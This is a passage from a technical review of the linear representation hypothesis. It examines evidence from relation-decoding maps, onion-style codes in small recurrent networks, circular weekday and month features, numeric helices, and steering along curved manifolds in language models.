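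A relation would refute this theory if its pairs appear together many thousands of times and the model answers it correctly, but even a well-trained linear map fails. A working map for rare pairs would not refute the theory, because it allows exceptions below the frequency threshold.

Rohweder and colleagues' results support the theory only moderately. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3, the rank correlation between co-occurrence and faithfulness was 0.46 (1 would mean identical rankings). The frequency of the object alone correlated more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.57. These figures don't test the threshold directly, and the co-occurrence counts are crude because they include any two names that appear anywhere in the same document. But if a relation becomes linear because its subject and object appear together in the training data, it is surprising that the object's frequency alone predicts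 linearity better than co-occurrence does.

Within the capital-city relation, the map got 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset right, but only 5 of the 13 added ones, which are rarer in text. OLMo-3 knew all 22 capitals, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the gap. The gap fits the frequency theory, but with so few countries it could be chance.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations may also fail because they have too many possible answers, such as all personal names. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own table past tenses have 76 different answers in the dataset and pass easily, while Pokémon evolutions have 44 and fail. Companies and their chief executives are both rare pairs and have a huge range of answers, so their results can't show whether rarity or range is the cause. A better test would be to train several small models on the same facts, changing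 only how often each pair appears. If the frequent pairs were no more linear than the rare ones, co-occurrence would not be the cause.

Rohweder and colleagues propose a third account, in which linearity depends on what the model associates with a subject when no relation is specified. They built a reader from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with a subject's name in place of the brackets, and measured how highly it ranked the model's answer to each relation's question. Although the reader received no information about the relation, its scores correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo-3 and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. However, the account does worst on the relations that matter most here. Faithfulness for fathers, mothers and chief executives was 26 to 38 percentage points below what the reader's scores predicted.

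### Better probes for the missing facts

An affine map may exist even when the one researchers estimated fails. With 4,096 dimensions, some affine map almost certainly fits the 90 known companies exactly. A test can therefore falsify only a claim about *new* companies, and its result depends on how well researchers estimate the map.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried linear regression, with only eight examples. Such a regression can output only mixtures of the eight final activations it was trained on, so it would be unlikely to produce the name of a ninth chief executive even if the information were perfectly linear. The Jacobian method avoids this restriction, but it measures slopes at the example subjects, so it can miss a pattern that holds across larger distances.

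In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), Valer, Gresele and colleagues trained linear probes to reproduce the model's probabilities for a question's possible answers, using only the activation for the text the question was about. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, these probes found linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed, so a failure of that method is not enough to reject linearity. But their questions, such as whether a sentence is in the past, present or future tense, had only a few possible answers.

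In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained affine probes on many more subjects and scored them against the whole vocabulary. On facts that each of three models knew, the probes' top answer was right 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy varied by relation, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was 86 per cent for languages spoken but 35 per cent for place of birth. Their wider dataset includes companies' main founders but not chief executives, fathers or mothers, so the relations with the worst failures in GPT-J still need to be tested this way.

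A more flexible probe may not settle whether the representation is linear either. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) tests family relations with a bilinear probe. In its simplest form, the probe's score is sᵀMo, where s and o are the subject's and object's activations and M is a matrix. For any given o, this score is a linear function of s. If such a probe identified fathers where the affine map failed, that would therefore be evidence for a linear code in the subject's activation.

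### What the failures refute

The GPT-J results count against the claim that one affine map, estimated from slopes at eight subjects, reproduces the model's step from company to chief executive. They don't refute a linear code for the company itself. A model that identifies a company from linear features and then looks up its chief executive in a later layer could fail the test, just as linear probes failed to read disc colour from "mine" and "turn" in Othello.

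Ravfogel and colleagues' theory also combines a linear code with a nonlinear step, but it doesn't explain these failures. In their construction, a subject's vector contains one block for each relation, and each block holds the answer for its relation. A small nonlinear network passes on the block for the queried relation and sets the others to zero. Choosing the block is nonlinear, but once the relation is fixed, the network only copies that block, which is a linear operation that the Jacobian would recover exactly. If GPT-J stored chief executives this way, the linear map should have recovered them.

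The answer may still take a linear form later in the model, since the final scoring step is linear, even when no linear map recovers it from an earlier activation at the subject. This failure is a counterexample to the strong version only if the model represents the chief executive at that earlier point and uses it there in a nonlinear form. Showing this would take the same kinds of probe comparisons and edits as in Othello, with many companies.

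The causality scores do not show whether GPT-J's activations encode chief executives linearly. Edits derived from the map made the model name a chosen chief executive 31 per cent of the time, although the map predicted the right one only 6 per cent of the time. The edits may have worked because the activation contains a partly linear code for chief executives. They may also have worked because changing the input to a smooth function along its gradient can often move the output towards a chosen one, whether or not the input stores that output as a feature.

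A high faithfulness score is good evidence that the step from subject to object is roughly affine, but weak evidence that the model has a separate linear map for each relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract broad, recurring properties and "do not encode distinct relations". Rohweder and colleagues found something similar when they combined the constant from the capital map with the matrix from the largest-city map. The hybrid named 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original capital map, while the constant alone named none. The matrix seems to supply something like "places associated with this country", and the constant turns that into a capital.

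## Small recurrent networks that store tokens by size instead of direction

A clear counterexample to the strong version would be a feature that a network uses but does not represent as a direction. Neither the Othello boards nor the missing chief executives supplied one. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clearer case by training small networks to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. To do this, a network must store which token came where, and all its information about the list must pass through one vector.

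### Nine tokens in one vector

Each list contains one to nine tokens, picked at random from 30 symbols. A special token after the list marks the point where the network must start repeating it. During the repetition, the network receives each token it produces as its next input.

The networks are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a single vector, its state, from step to step. A GRU updates its state by

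h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t−1) + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here u_t is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. A value near 0 keeps the old content, and a value near 1 overwrites it.

Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 dimensions on a million lists. On 5,000 new lists, the smallest network repeated 95 per cent without a mistake, and networks with 128 or more dimensions repeated nearly all of them.

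### Searching for a subspace per position

They first guessed that the network stores each position in its own linear subspace. To test this, they froze the GRU and used interchange interventions with a learned rotation. They also learned which position, if any, each rotated coordinate belongs to, rather than fixing the size of each subspace in advance. Positions may need different amounts of room, since every list has a first token and only the longest have a ninth.

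If the base list is "x d y c" and the source list is "b q a r", swapping the subspaces for positions one and three should make the network output "b d a c". The test swapped about half the positions at once, and the whole output had to be right.

This worked only in the two largest networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network could store "b d a c" as "bd", "da" and "ac". This code suits a network that receives its own output as input, because after producing "d" it can get the next token from the pair that starts with "d". Lists with repeated tokens need some further mechanism. To test for this code, they changed one token at a time by replacing the two pairs that contain it.

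The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a rival hypothesis, in which each position has its own scale.

| Dimensions | Lists repeated correctly | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
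| 512 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The pair scores of 0.01 in the two smallest networks count against both linear hypotheses, because Csordás and colleagues show that any network with a working subspace for each position would pass the pair test. The pair test changes only one token, as the scale-based test does, so it is a fairer comparison than the harsher single-position test.

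### Whether the search was too weak

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the learned rotation was bad at finding subspaces in small networks. They trained GRUs of the same sizes on the same task but replaced the feedback with a blank token at every step of the repeat phase. With 64 dimensions, this network solved the task perfectly, and the pair search scored 0.95. The search can therefore find linear structure in 64 dimensions.

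The control does not cover the 48-dimensional network. Without feedback, a network of that size did not learn the task well, and the pair search scored only 0.18. The paper's appendix describes the pair search as successful at all sizes, but it succeeded only at 64 dimensions and above.

Csordás and colleagues point out that a linear code has to distinguish close to 300 combinations of token and position, many more than the network's 64 dimensions, while a code based on size needs only 30 directions. But lack of room doesn't fully explain why the small networks store tokens by size, because the control network, which had no feedback, learned a linear code with the same 64 dimensions. Feedback also matters because it makes the code based on size usable.

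### A size for each position

The clue was how the gates close in networks of different sizes. In the 1,024-dimensional network, each coordinate's gate closes sharply at a particular point in the list, which freezes that coordinate and dedicates it to one position. In the 64-dimensional network, all the gates close gradually and together.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose u_t is just the vector of the current token, and the gates are 1 for the first token, 0.25 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The final state is then

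0.675 x₁ + 0.225 x₂ + 0.1 x₃

A token has the same vector wherever it appears in the list, and only the size of its contribution to the network's state encodes its position. To repeat the list, the network outputs the token with the largest contribution. That token is then fed back as input, so the network can subtract the token's contribution, which leaves the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

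They also built a toy model in which each token's contribution is 0.4 times the size of the one before. With any ratio below 0.5, each token outweighs all later ones combined (here the later ones add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 0.67 of its size). All five trained copies repeated the validation lists perfectly.

To test the idea in the trained GRUs, they replaced token p at position j with token q by adding a vector:

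new state = old state + s_j ⊙ (e_q − e_p), with s_j = gγʲ + βj + c

Each token has one learned vector e, shared by all positions. The numbers g, γ, β and c are learned separately for each coordinate. This is the scale-based edit in the table, and it worked 83 per cent of the time with 48 dimensions and 87 per cent with 64. With γ and β fixed at 1, so that the scale could no longer change exponentially with position, accuracy was only 21 per cent.

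### Three digits in one number

Decimal notation works the same way. The number 352 is 3 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1, so it holds three digits, and the size of each term shows its digit's place.

No linear function of a whole number from 0 to 999 gives its middle digit. A linear function rises or falls steadily, but the middle digit climbs to 9 at 90 and drops back to 0 at 100. Over this range, the best straight line explains 99 per cent of the variance in the first digit, 1 per cent in the middle digit and 0.01 per cent in the last. Finding the middle digit of 352 requires identifying the 3, subtracting 300, and counting the tens in 52.

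Editing this code is additive, so it is simpler than reading it, which is nonlinear. Adding two tens to 352 changes the 5 to a 7 and gives 372. The same addition works whatever the other digits are, provided one knows that the old digit was 5.

Elhage and colleagues described a very similar code in an appendix in 2022. It packs two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and below 1, into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

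The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is 0.352. The first decimal place holds x rounded down, and the rest hold y. A network can't round exactly, because rounding involves jumps, but it can approximate the jumps with steep slopes. Even with fairly gentle slopes and Z = 3, this code lost less information about random values of x and y than keeping just one of them or their average. Elhage and colleagues still thought large models were unlikely to use such codes everywhere. They expected a fundamental problem for interpretability only if a network did complex computation without first separating the two numbers.

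The argument about digits carries over to vectors. Take lists of two tokens, each either a or b, and let the state be the first token's vector plus 0.4 times the second's. A linear probe for "the second token is a" has to score "aa" above "bb" and "ba" above "ab". Let D be the probe's score for the vector of a minus its score for the vector of b. Then

score(aa) − score(bb) = 1.4 D

score(ba) − score(ab) = −0.6 D

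These cannot both be positive, so no linear probe works. In a trained GRU, different coordinates can fade at different rates, so the impossibility is only approximate. Csordás and colleagues measured how well various decoders recovered the list from the state of the 64-dimensional network:

| Decoder | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.04 |
| New GRU without feedback | 0.25 |
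| New GRU with feedback | 0.98 |
| Probe designed to peel off one token at a time | 0.97 |

These scores count a list as correct only if every token is right. A probe that got half the tokens right would recover only about 1 per cent of seven-token lists, so the linear probe may still read some tokens well. If the network uses the onion code, the probe should read the first token best and later ones progressively worse. Scoring each position separately would test this.

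In Othello, a nonlinear probe found information that the linear probe had missed. Here both probes score near zero, although the network repeats the list correctly 97 per cent of the time. A researcher who relied on that method alone might wrongly conclude that the state did not contain the list.

### Addition holds, scaling fails

Olah's revised definition, in Anthropic's 2024 notes, requires features to combine by addition and a longer vector to mean more of the same feature. The onion code meets the addition requirement because its state is a sum with one term per token in the list.

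Storing tokens by size fails the scaling requirement. Multiplying the 50 in 352 by ten gives 500, which means five hundreds rather than a stronger version of five tens. In the toy model, multiplying the second token's contribution by 2.5 turns it into the contribution of the same token in first position. The network uses size to encode position, so size can't also encode intensity.

The onion code is also an extreme case of the gap that Garg and colleagues describe between adding features linearly and reading them linearly. Their features can vary continuously in strength. If the onion code's tokens did too, even a nonlinear decoder could not tell a token in first position from the same token in second position at 2.5 times the strength. The code avoids this ambiguity only because each token is either present or absent.

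*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) puts more weight on the addition. Zhang and McCoy trained three kinds of recurrent network, each with 256 dimensions, to copy or reverse lists of six tokens. They then approximated each final state by a sum of terms that each combine a token vector with a position vector. The network's decoder still produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time on average when it received this approximation instead of the real state. But linear probes did worse at some positions in the GRUs and in a related design, the LSTM. Zhang and McCoy call such sums "multi-dimensionally linear" and argue that they can also describe the onion code.

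This is compatible with the finding of Csordás and colleagues. Zhang and McCoy's formula guarantees a linear readout when the position vectors are linearly independent. In a pure onion code, each position has only a number, such as 1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, and two numbers are never linearly independent. The onion code is linear in the sense that its parts add up, but not in the sense that a linear probe can recover them or that size measures intensity.

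### What the successful edit leaves open

The scale-based edit scored 0.94 in the 1,024-dimensional network, even though that network stores each position in a separate subspace. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can also imitate this code. The gates in all their networks close in order, and the edit has separate numbers for each coordinate, so it can let some coordinates fade early and others late.

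More generally, the edit always adds the same vector for a given position, old token and new token. Some edit of this kind will work whenever tokens contribute by addition, as they do under both codes. The formula for s_j restricts which vectors the edit can add, but this matters only in small networks. In the networks trained without feedback, which use linear codes, the edit scored 0.41 with 64 dimensions but 0.98 with 1,024. A high score is therefore some evidence for an onion code in a small network, but almost none in a large one.

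Several results strongly support an onion code in the 64-dimensional network. The pair search fails there but works on the control, the gates fade together, and the decoders that recover the list are those that peel off its tokens one at a time. The 128-dimensional network appears to mix the onion code with a linear one, since its pair score is 0.54 and a linear probe recovers 31 per cent of lists.

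For the same reason, a working steering vector in a language model is evidence that a feature contributes by addition, but it does not show that a linear probe can read the feature.

### How far the counterexample reaches

The result refutes the strong version as a claim about neural networks in general, because these GRUs use features that they don't represent as directions. The task fixed these features in advance, and the network has to use them to repeat the list. Defenders could still say the strong version was only ever about large models or language models, but that is a narrower claim.

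The code may not be common in such models, for two reasons. A network can unpack it only in order, so it suits a list that must be reproduced forwards or backwards, but not a memory that the network must consult at any point. It also needs numerical precision. With the toy model's ratio of 0.4, the ninth token's contribution is about 0.0007 times the size of the first. However, Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs learn the code easily even in a 16-bit format whose values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. They suggest that the code is spread across many coordinates, but don't know how much it can hold.

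A transformer also has less need for an onion code, because its attention blocks can look back at each token in a list and it doesn't have to store the whole list in one vector. State-space models, a newer family of recurrent language models, have a fixed-size state, so they are more likely to use such codes. Csordás and colleagues tested neither kind of model, but they suspect that onion codes can arise in both, because a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively small activations.

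### Nonlinear codes in pretrained language models

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable in a nonlinear form. A causal variable here is a quantity in a description of the model's algorithm, such as "these two objects match", that researchers can change inside the model with the effects the description predicts. Geiger also co-wrote the paper on GRUs, and so is unlikely to overlook nonlinear codes.

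However, the absence of examples is weak evidence because, as Geiger and colleagues note, the many studies they list, on topics from arithmetic to truthfulness, all assume that a linear map will reveal the variable if it is there. Such studies would miss an onion code. An onion code could also explain why linear decoding fails for companies' chief executives in GPT-J, but so could many other things.

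The September 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues lists an onion code only in GRUs. For pretrained language models, it lists circles for days and months, spirals for numbers and chemical elements, and one other nonlinear form for the word "an" in GPT2-Large. Whether these contradict the 2025 statement depends on the definition of "linear". Lee and colleagues count the circles as nonlinear, while Geiger and colleagues describe them as linear features with more than one dimension.

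*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests more directly whether five attention heads that write a token's position into the activation encode it in the size of the vector they write. Size correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31). The heads instead wrote position as a smooth curve along two fixed axes. This is evidence that those heads don't encode position by size, but it has little bearing on other features.

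*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It proposes, as a working hypothesis, that in some transformers the length of the activation carries information about how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammatical structure. If so, the feature would be stored by size, but it would not be an onion code, which needs several values stacked at different scales.

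The proposal applies even to models with layer normalisation. In these models, a block receives the same input from h and from 2h, which makes a model less likely to store a feature in the activation's total length. Normalisation doesn't erase that length completely, because a model can keep one large constant component, and the block can compare everything else with it. An onion code is even less vulnerable to normalisation, because rescaling 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1 by a common factor leaves their ratios unchanged, and the ratios determine which token comes first.

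*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. It argues that layer normalisation and superposition push models towards features that share a direction or lie on curved surfaces. But the version it rejects also requires the directions to be universal, scalable and disentangled, so a model could violate it while still giving every feature a direction.

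## Days of the week arranged in a circle

The known onion codes are all in small recurrent networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that several pretrained language models place the days of the week in calendar order around one circle and the months around another. This is the best-known challenge in pretrained language models to the idea that every concept has its own direction.

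### Features that need two dimensions

Every point in a plane has two coordinates, so one can always describe a two-dimensional feature as a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a rule for when such a split is artificial. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

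mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b)

Here p is the distribution of the feature's values over the texts where it is active. In the separable case, a and b are independent. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place. In a mixture, b is exactly zero in a share w of cases, as δ(b) indicates, and those cases don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would form a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because a text about a poodle would have a value of zero on every other breed's axis. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

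A circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other and no straight line contains more than two of its points. The coordinates satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x narrows y down to at most two values, and this stays true however the circle is rotated.

Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

S = min I(a; b), over all rotations

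M = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ), over all v and c

I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about b from a. S is the mutual information left after the rotation that reduces it most, so a high S means the feature is hard to separate. M is the largest share of the points f that fit into a thin straight strip, with ε = 0.1. If a feature uses one axis 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, a strip along the first axis holds 60 per cent of the points, and M is about 0.6. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this work, most candidates in GPT-2 have S below 0.2 and M above 0.4. An irreducible feature should have a higher S and a lower M.

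### The search through a dictionary

Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. They expected an autoencoder to learn many similar dictionary vectors spaced around the circle, rather than just the two needed to span its plane. With only two, almost every weekday would require both, and training penalises the use of many vectors at once. A toy autoencoder with ten vectors, trained on points from a single circle, learned such an arrangement. An irreducible feature should therefore appear as a cluster of dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity.

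"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" sorted about 25,000 vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M), where S is the separability index and M is the mixture index. The days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, so the ranks mainly test the score rather than reveal new features. When the two indices were combined another way, the days ranked 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

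The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B. They found the days and months again, but no other interpretable feature that was obviously irreducible. Such features may be rare, or the method may miss those with more than two dimensions. The search therefore found a few exceptions to the rule of one dimension per feature, but it doesn't show that exceptions are common. A critic would need to show that to refute the softened "vast majority" version of the claim.

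The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, the directions in which the points vary most after the first. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active, so the shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring. Each day is a ray from the tip of the cone, and its points move towards the tip as the feature weakens, as Olah's revised definition requires.

### Seven corners of a heptagon

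Place the seven days at equal steps of 360/7, or 51.4, degrees around a circle of radius 1. The projection of each day on Monday's direction is the cosine of its angle from Monday:

| Day | Angle from Monday | Projection on Monday's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday without error, and the same method works for each of the other six days. A researcher who trained these seven yes-or-no probes would get perfect scores without learning that the days are arranged in a circle.

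Yet no single direction represents the whole concept. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along Monday's direction. Tilting that direction by a quarter of a step (13 degrees) gives all seven days different values, but they fall in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday, which is not the order of the week. Monday and Friday are also the only days that a single threshold on this line can separate from the other six.

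"The next day" also cannot be a fixed direction in the way that "king" to "queen" is supposed to be. Suppose each of the seven steps, from Monday to Tuesday and so on back to Monday, were a positive multiple of one vector g. The steps return to their starting point, so they add up to zero:

(α₁ + α₂ + … + α₇) g = 0

The α's are positive, so g must be zero. This holds whether or not a network arranges the days in a circle. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their directions only for concepts with two values. A rotation by 51.4 degrees takes each day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map, but it is not the addition of a vector.

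"Day of the week" is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. It is still consistent with the claim that every concept occupies a linear subspace, because all seven days lie in one plane and linear probes can read them. Unlike the angles in the table, these two facts don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

### Changing the day inside the model

The circular arrangement seen in a plot might not affect what the model does. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every day with one to seven days added and every month with one to twelve months added.

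| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but can't do either task.

In the other two models, they edited the activation at the token for the starting day. They reduced the activations to their top five principal components and fitted a linear map P from these to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Friday, they computed

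h(new) = h̄ + WᵀP⁺( circle(Friday) − P W h̄ )

where h̄ is the average activation over all prompts, W extracts the five components, and P⁺ turns a point on the circle back into those components. The edit uses the ideal position of Friday, not an activation from a real Friday prompt, and it sets everything outside the circle's plane to its average.

In the early layers, this intervention moved the answer almost as far as replacing the whole activation did. It usually worked better than swapping the five components and leaving the rest alone. Two numbers are therefore nearly enough to specify the starting day for the model. When Engels and colleagues placed the activation at points across the plane, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

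The plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as the fitted plane, although Engels and colleagues had found it without using these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the average score difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (negative numbers favour the new answer). When they applied the two layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane shifted the difference to −2.32, while the fitted plane no longer had a clear effect.

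### A counterexample and a new definition

The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After the discussion it provoked, Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally" to the title. They now split the hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that activations are sparse sums of these representations. They now dispute only the first. In a footnote, they call the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension.

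Olah redefined linearity as addition and scaling in response to the same work. This can look like an attempt to save the claim, since the definition changed to accommodate a counterexample. Lee and colleagues still list the circles as counterexamples to the strong version of the claim.

In his defence, Olah writes in Anthropic's 2024 notes that an appendix promised in the 2022 paper, which would have extended its definition to features with several dimensions, never appeared. He also argues that definitions should change as understanding improves, and cites *Proofs and Refutations*, Imre Lakatos's book on how mathematicians revise definitions when they find counterexamples.

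A revision of this kind is legitimate if its supporters admit that the old claim was false and the new one still rules something out. Engels and colleagues meet both conditions. They replace a sum of single directions with

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each f is an irreducible feature with a few dimensions and each V places it in its own, nearly orthogonal subspace. They point out that this is stricter than the original, because one can always rewrite a sum of planes as a sum of lines. However, "a few" is not a number. Unless researchers set a limit in advance, they can meet each new counterexample by adding another dimension.

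### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers need more dimensions than weekdays. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number a in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B as

h(a) = C [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a fitted matrix. The first entry is a straight line, and each T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the version with four circles is called a generalised helix.

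A linear probe can read a number's last digit from a helix, but not from a single decimal number. On the ten-step circle, the direction for 7 gives cos(36° × (a − 7)). This equals 1 for numbers ending in 7, 0.81 for those ending in 6 or 8, and less for all others, so a linear probe can find the numbers ending in 7. On the two-step circle, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd numbers, and the sine is always zero, so the "circle" is an ordinary direction for parity.

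The small circles also make neighbouring numbers easier to distinguish. The hundred-step circle gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but the projection of 43 on the direction for 42 is 0.998. On the two-step circle, 42 and 43 point in opposite directions.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the helix fitted to the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, its top nine principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the principal components did better than the helix, so the activations may contain structure that the helix misses.

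Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis, which it is if that form allows each concept only one dimension. But nine coordinates in a space of thousands still make a low-dimensional linear subspace. Adding two numbers on a circle requires multiplying coordinates, because

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

The multiplication is nonlinear, but the hypothesis allows nonlinear computation.

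### A calendar circle that the model does not turn

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not start at August on the calendar circle and turn halfway round.

Using interchange interventions, they found that the model combines the month and the number of months in the feed-forward block of layer 18, at the last token. But their probes could not reliably find a calendar circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25. When they took the part of the activation that holds the sum in "6+8=" and inserted it into questions about months, the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. They also inserted the sum from month questions, such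 as "six months after August", into addition problems. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of these swaps, and never gave a month.

The same 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation for both plain addition and the calendar tasks. They write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 per cent. When they switched off only the two parity neurons, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected if the period-2 circle distinguishes neighbouring numbers.

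The edits by Engels and colleagues don't show whether the model rotates the circle or converts the day to a number. Moving the starting day around the circle changes which day the model reads, and that would change the answer in both cases. The errors they list for Mistral fit poorly with rotation. Adding seven days is a full rotation, which should be the easiest case, yet Mistral got all seven of those questions wrong.

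A calendar circle in the activations is not evidence that the model calculates with it. But the model still uses circles to compute the sum, so the claim that features are one-dimensional is not restored.

### Steering along the curve

If the days lie on a circle, adding the vector from Monday to Thursday moves the activation through the circle's interior. Halfway along, the activation is 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day stands out clearly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares this straight path with one that follows the curve.

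The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also measured how far the model's predictions strayed from those it makes without intervention, totalled over the whole path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 on the curve and 0.93 on the straight line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. Letters and people's ages, which lie on open curves, showed a similar gap.

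They then worked backwards from a smooth sequence of predictions, searching within a 32-dimensional subspace for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the curve through the averages explained 77 per cent of the variation along the paths they found, compared with 42 per cent for a straight line.

These results count against the idea that a straight line between two values passes through the values between them. They are consistent with the subspace version, since the straight path and the curve can lie in the same subspace. The two paths also share endpoints, so a researcher who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday can still add a vector. The curve matters for partial changes, such as making someone slightly older.

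### Spokes instead of a ring

When a curve is drawn through the averages for the seven days, its path between them is a guess. In 2024, Olah suggested testing whether the days form one continuous feature by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had seen a sign of this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" moved towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday. In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim examined the gaps between days more closely and found little in them.

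They moved the activation at the weekday token around the ring in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Activations in later layers and the model's predictions barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. When they measured how strongly small changes at each point of the plane affected layer 28, they found seven regions of low sensitivity, one for each day, running outwards from the centre like spokes. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the predictions changed much more smoothly, because little computation remains after that layer.

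The size of the effect depends on how one measures it. For small steps along the ring, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves, Mistral was 6.7 times as sensitive, and GPT-2 XL was 1.3 times as sensitive. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were only 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues also say it is not yet proven that low sensitivity indicates a natural activation.

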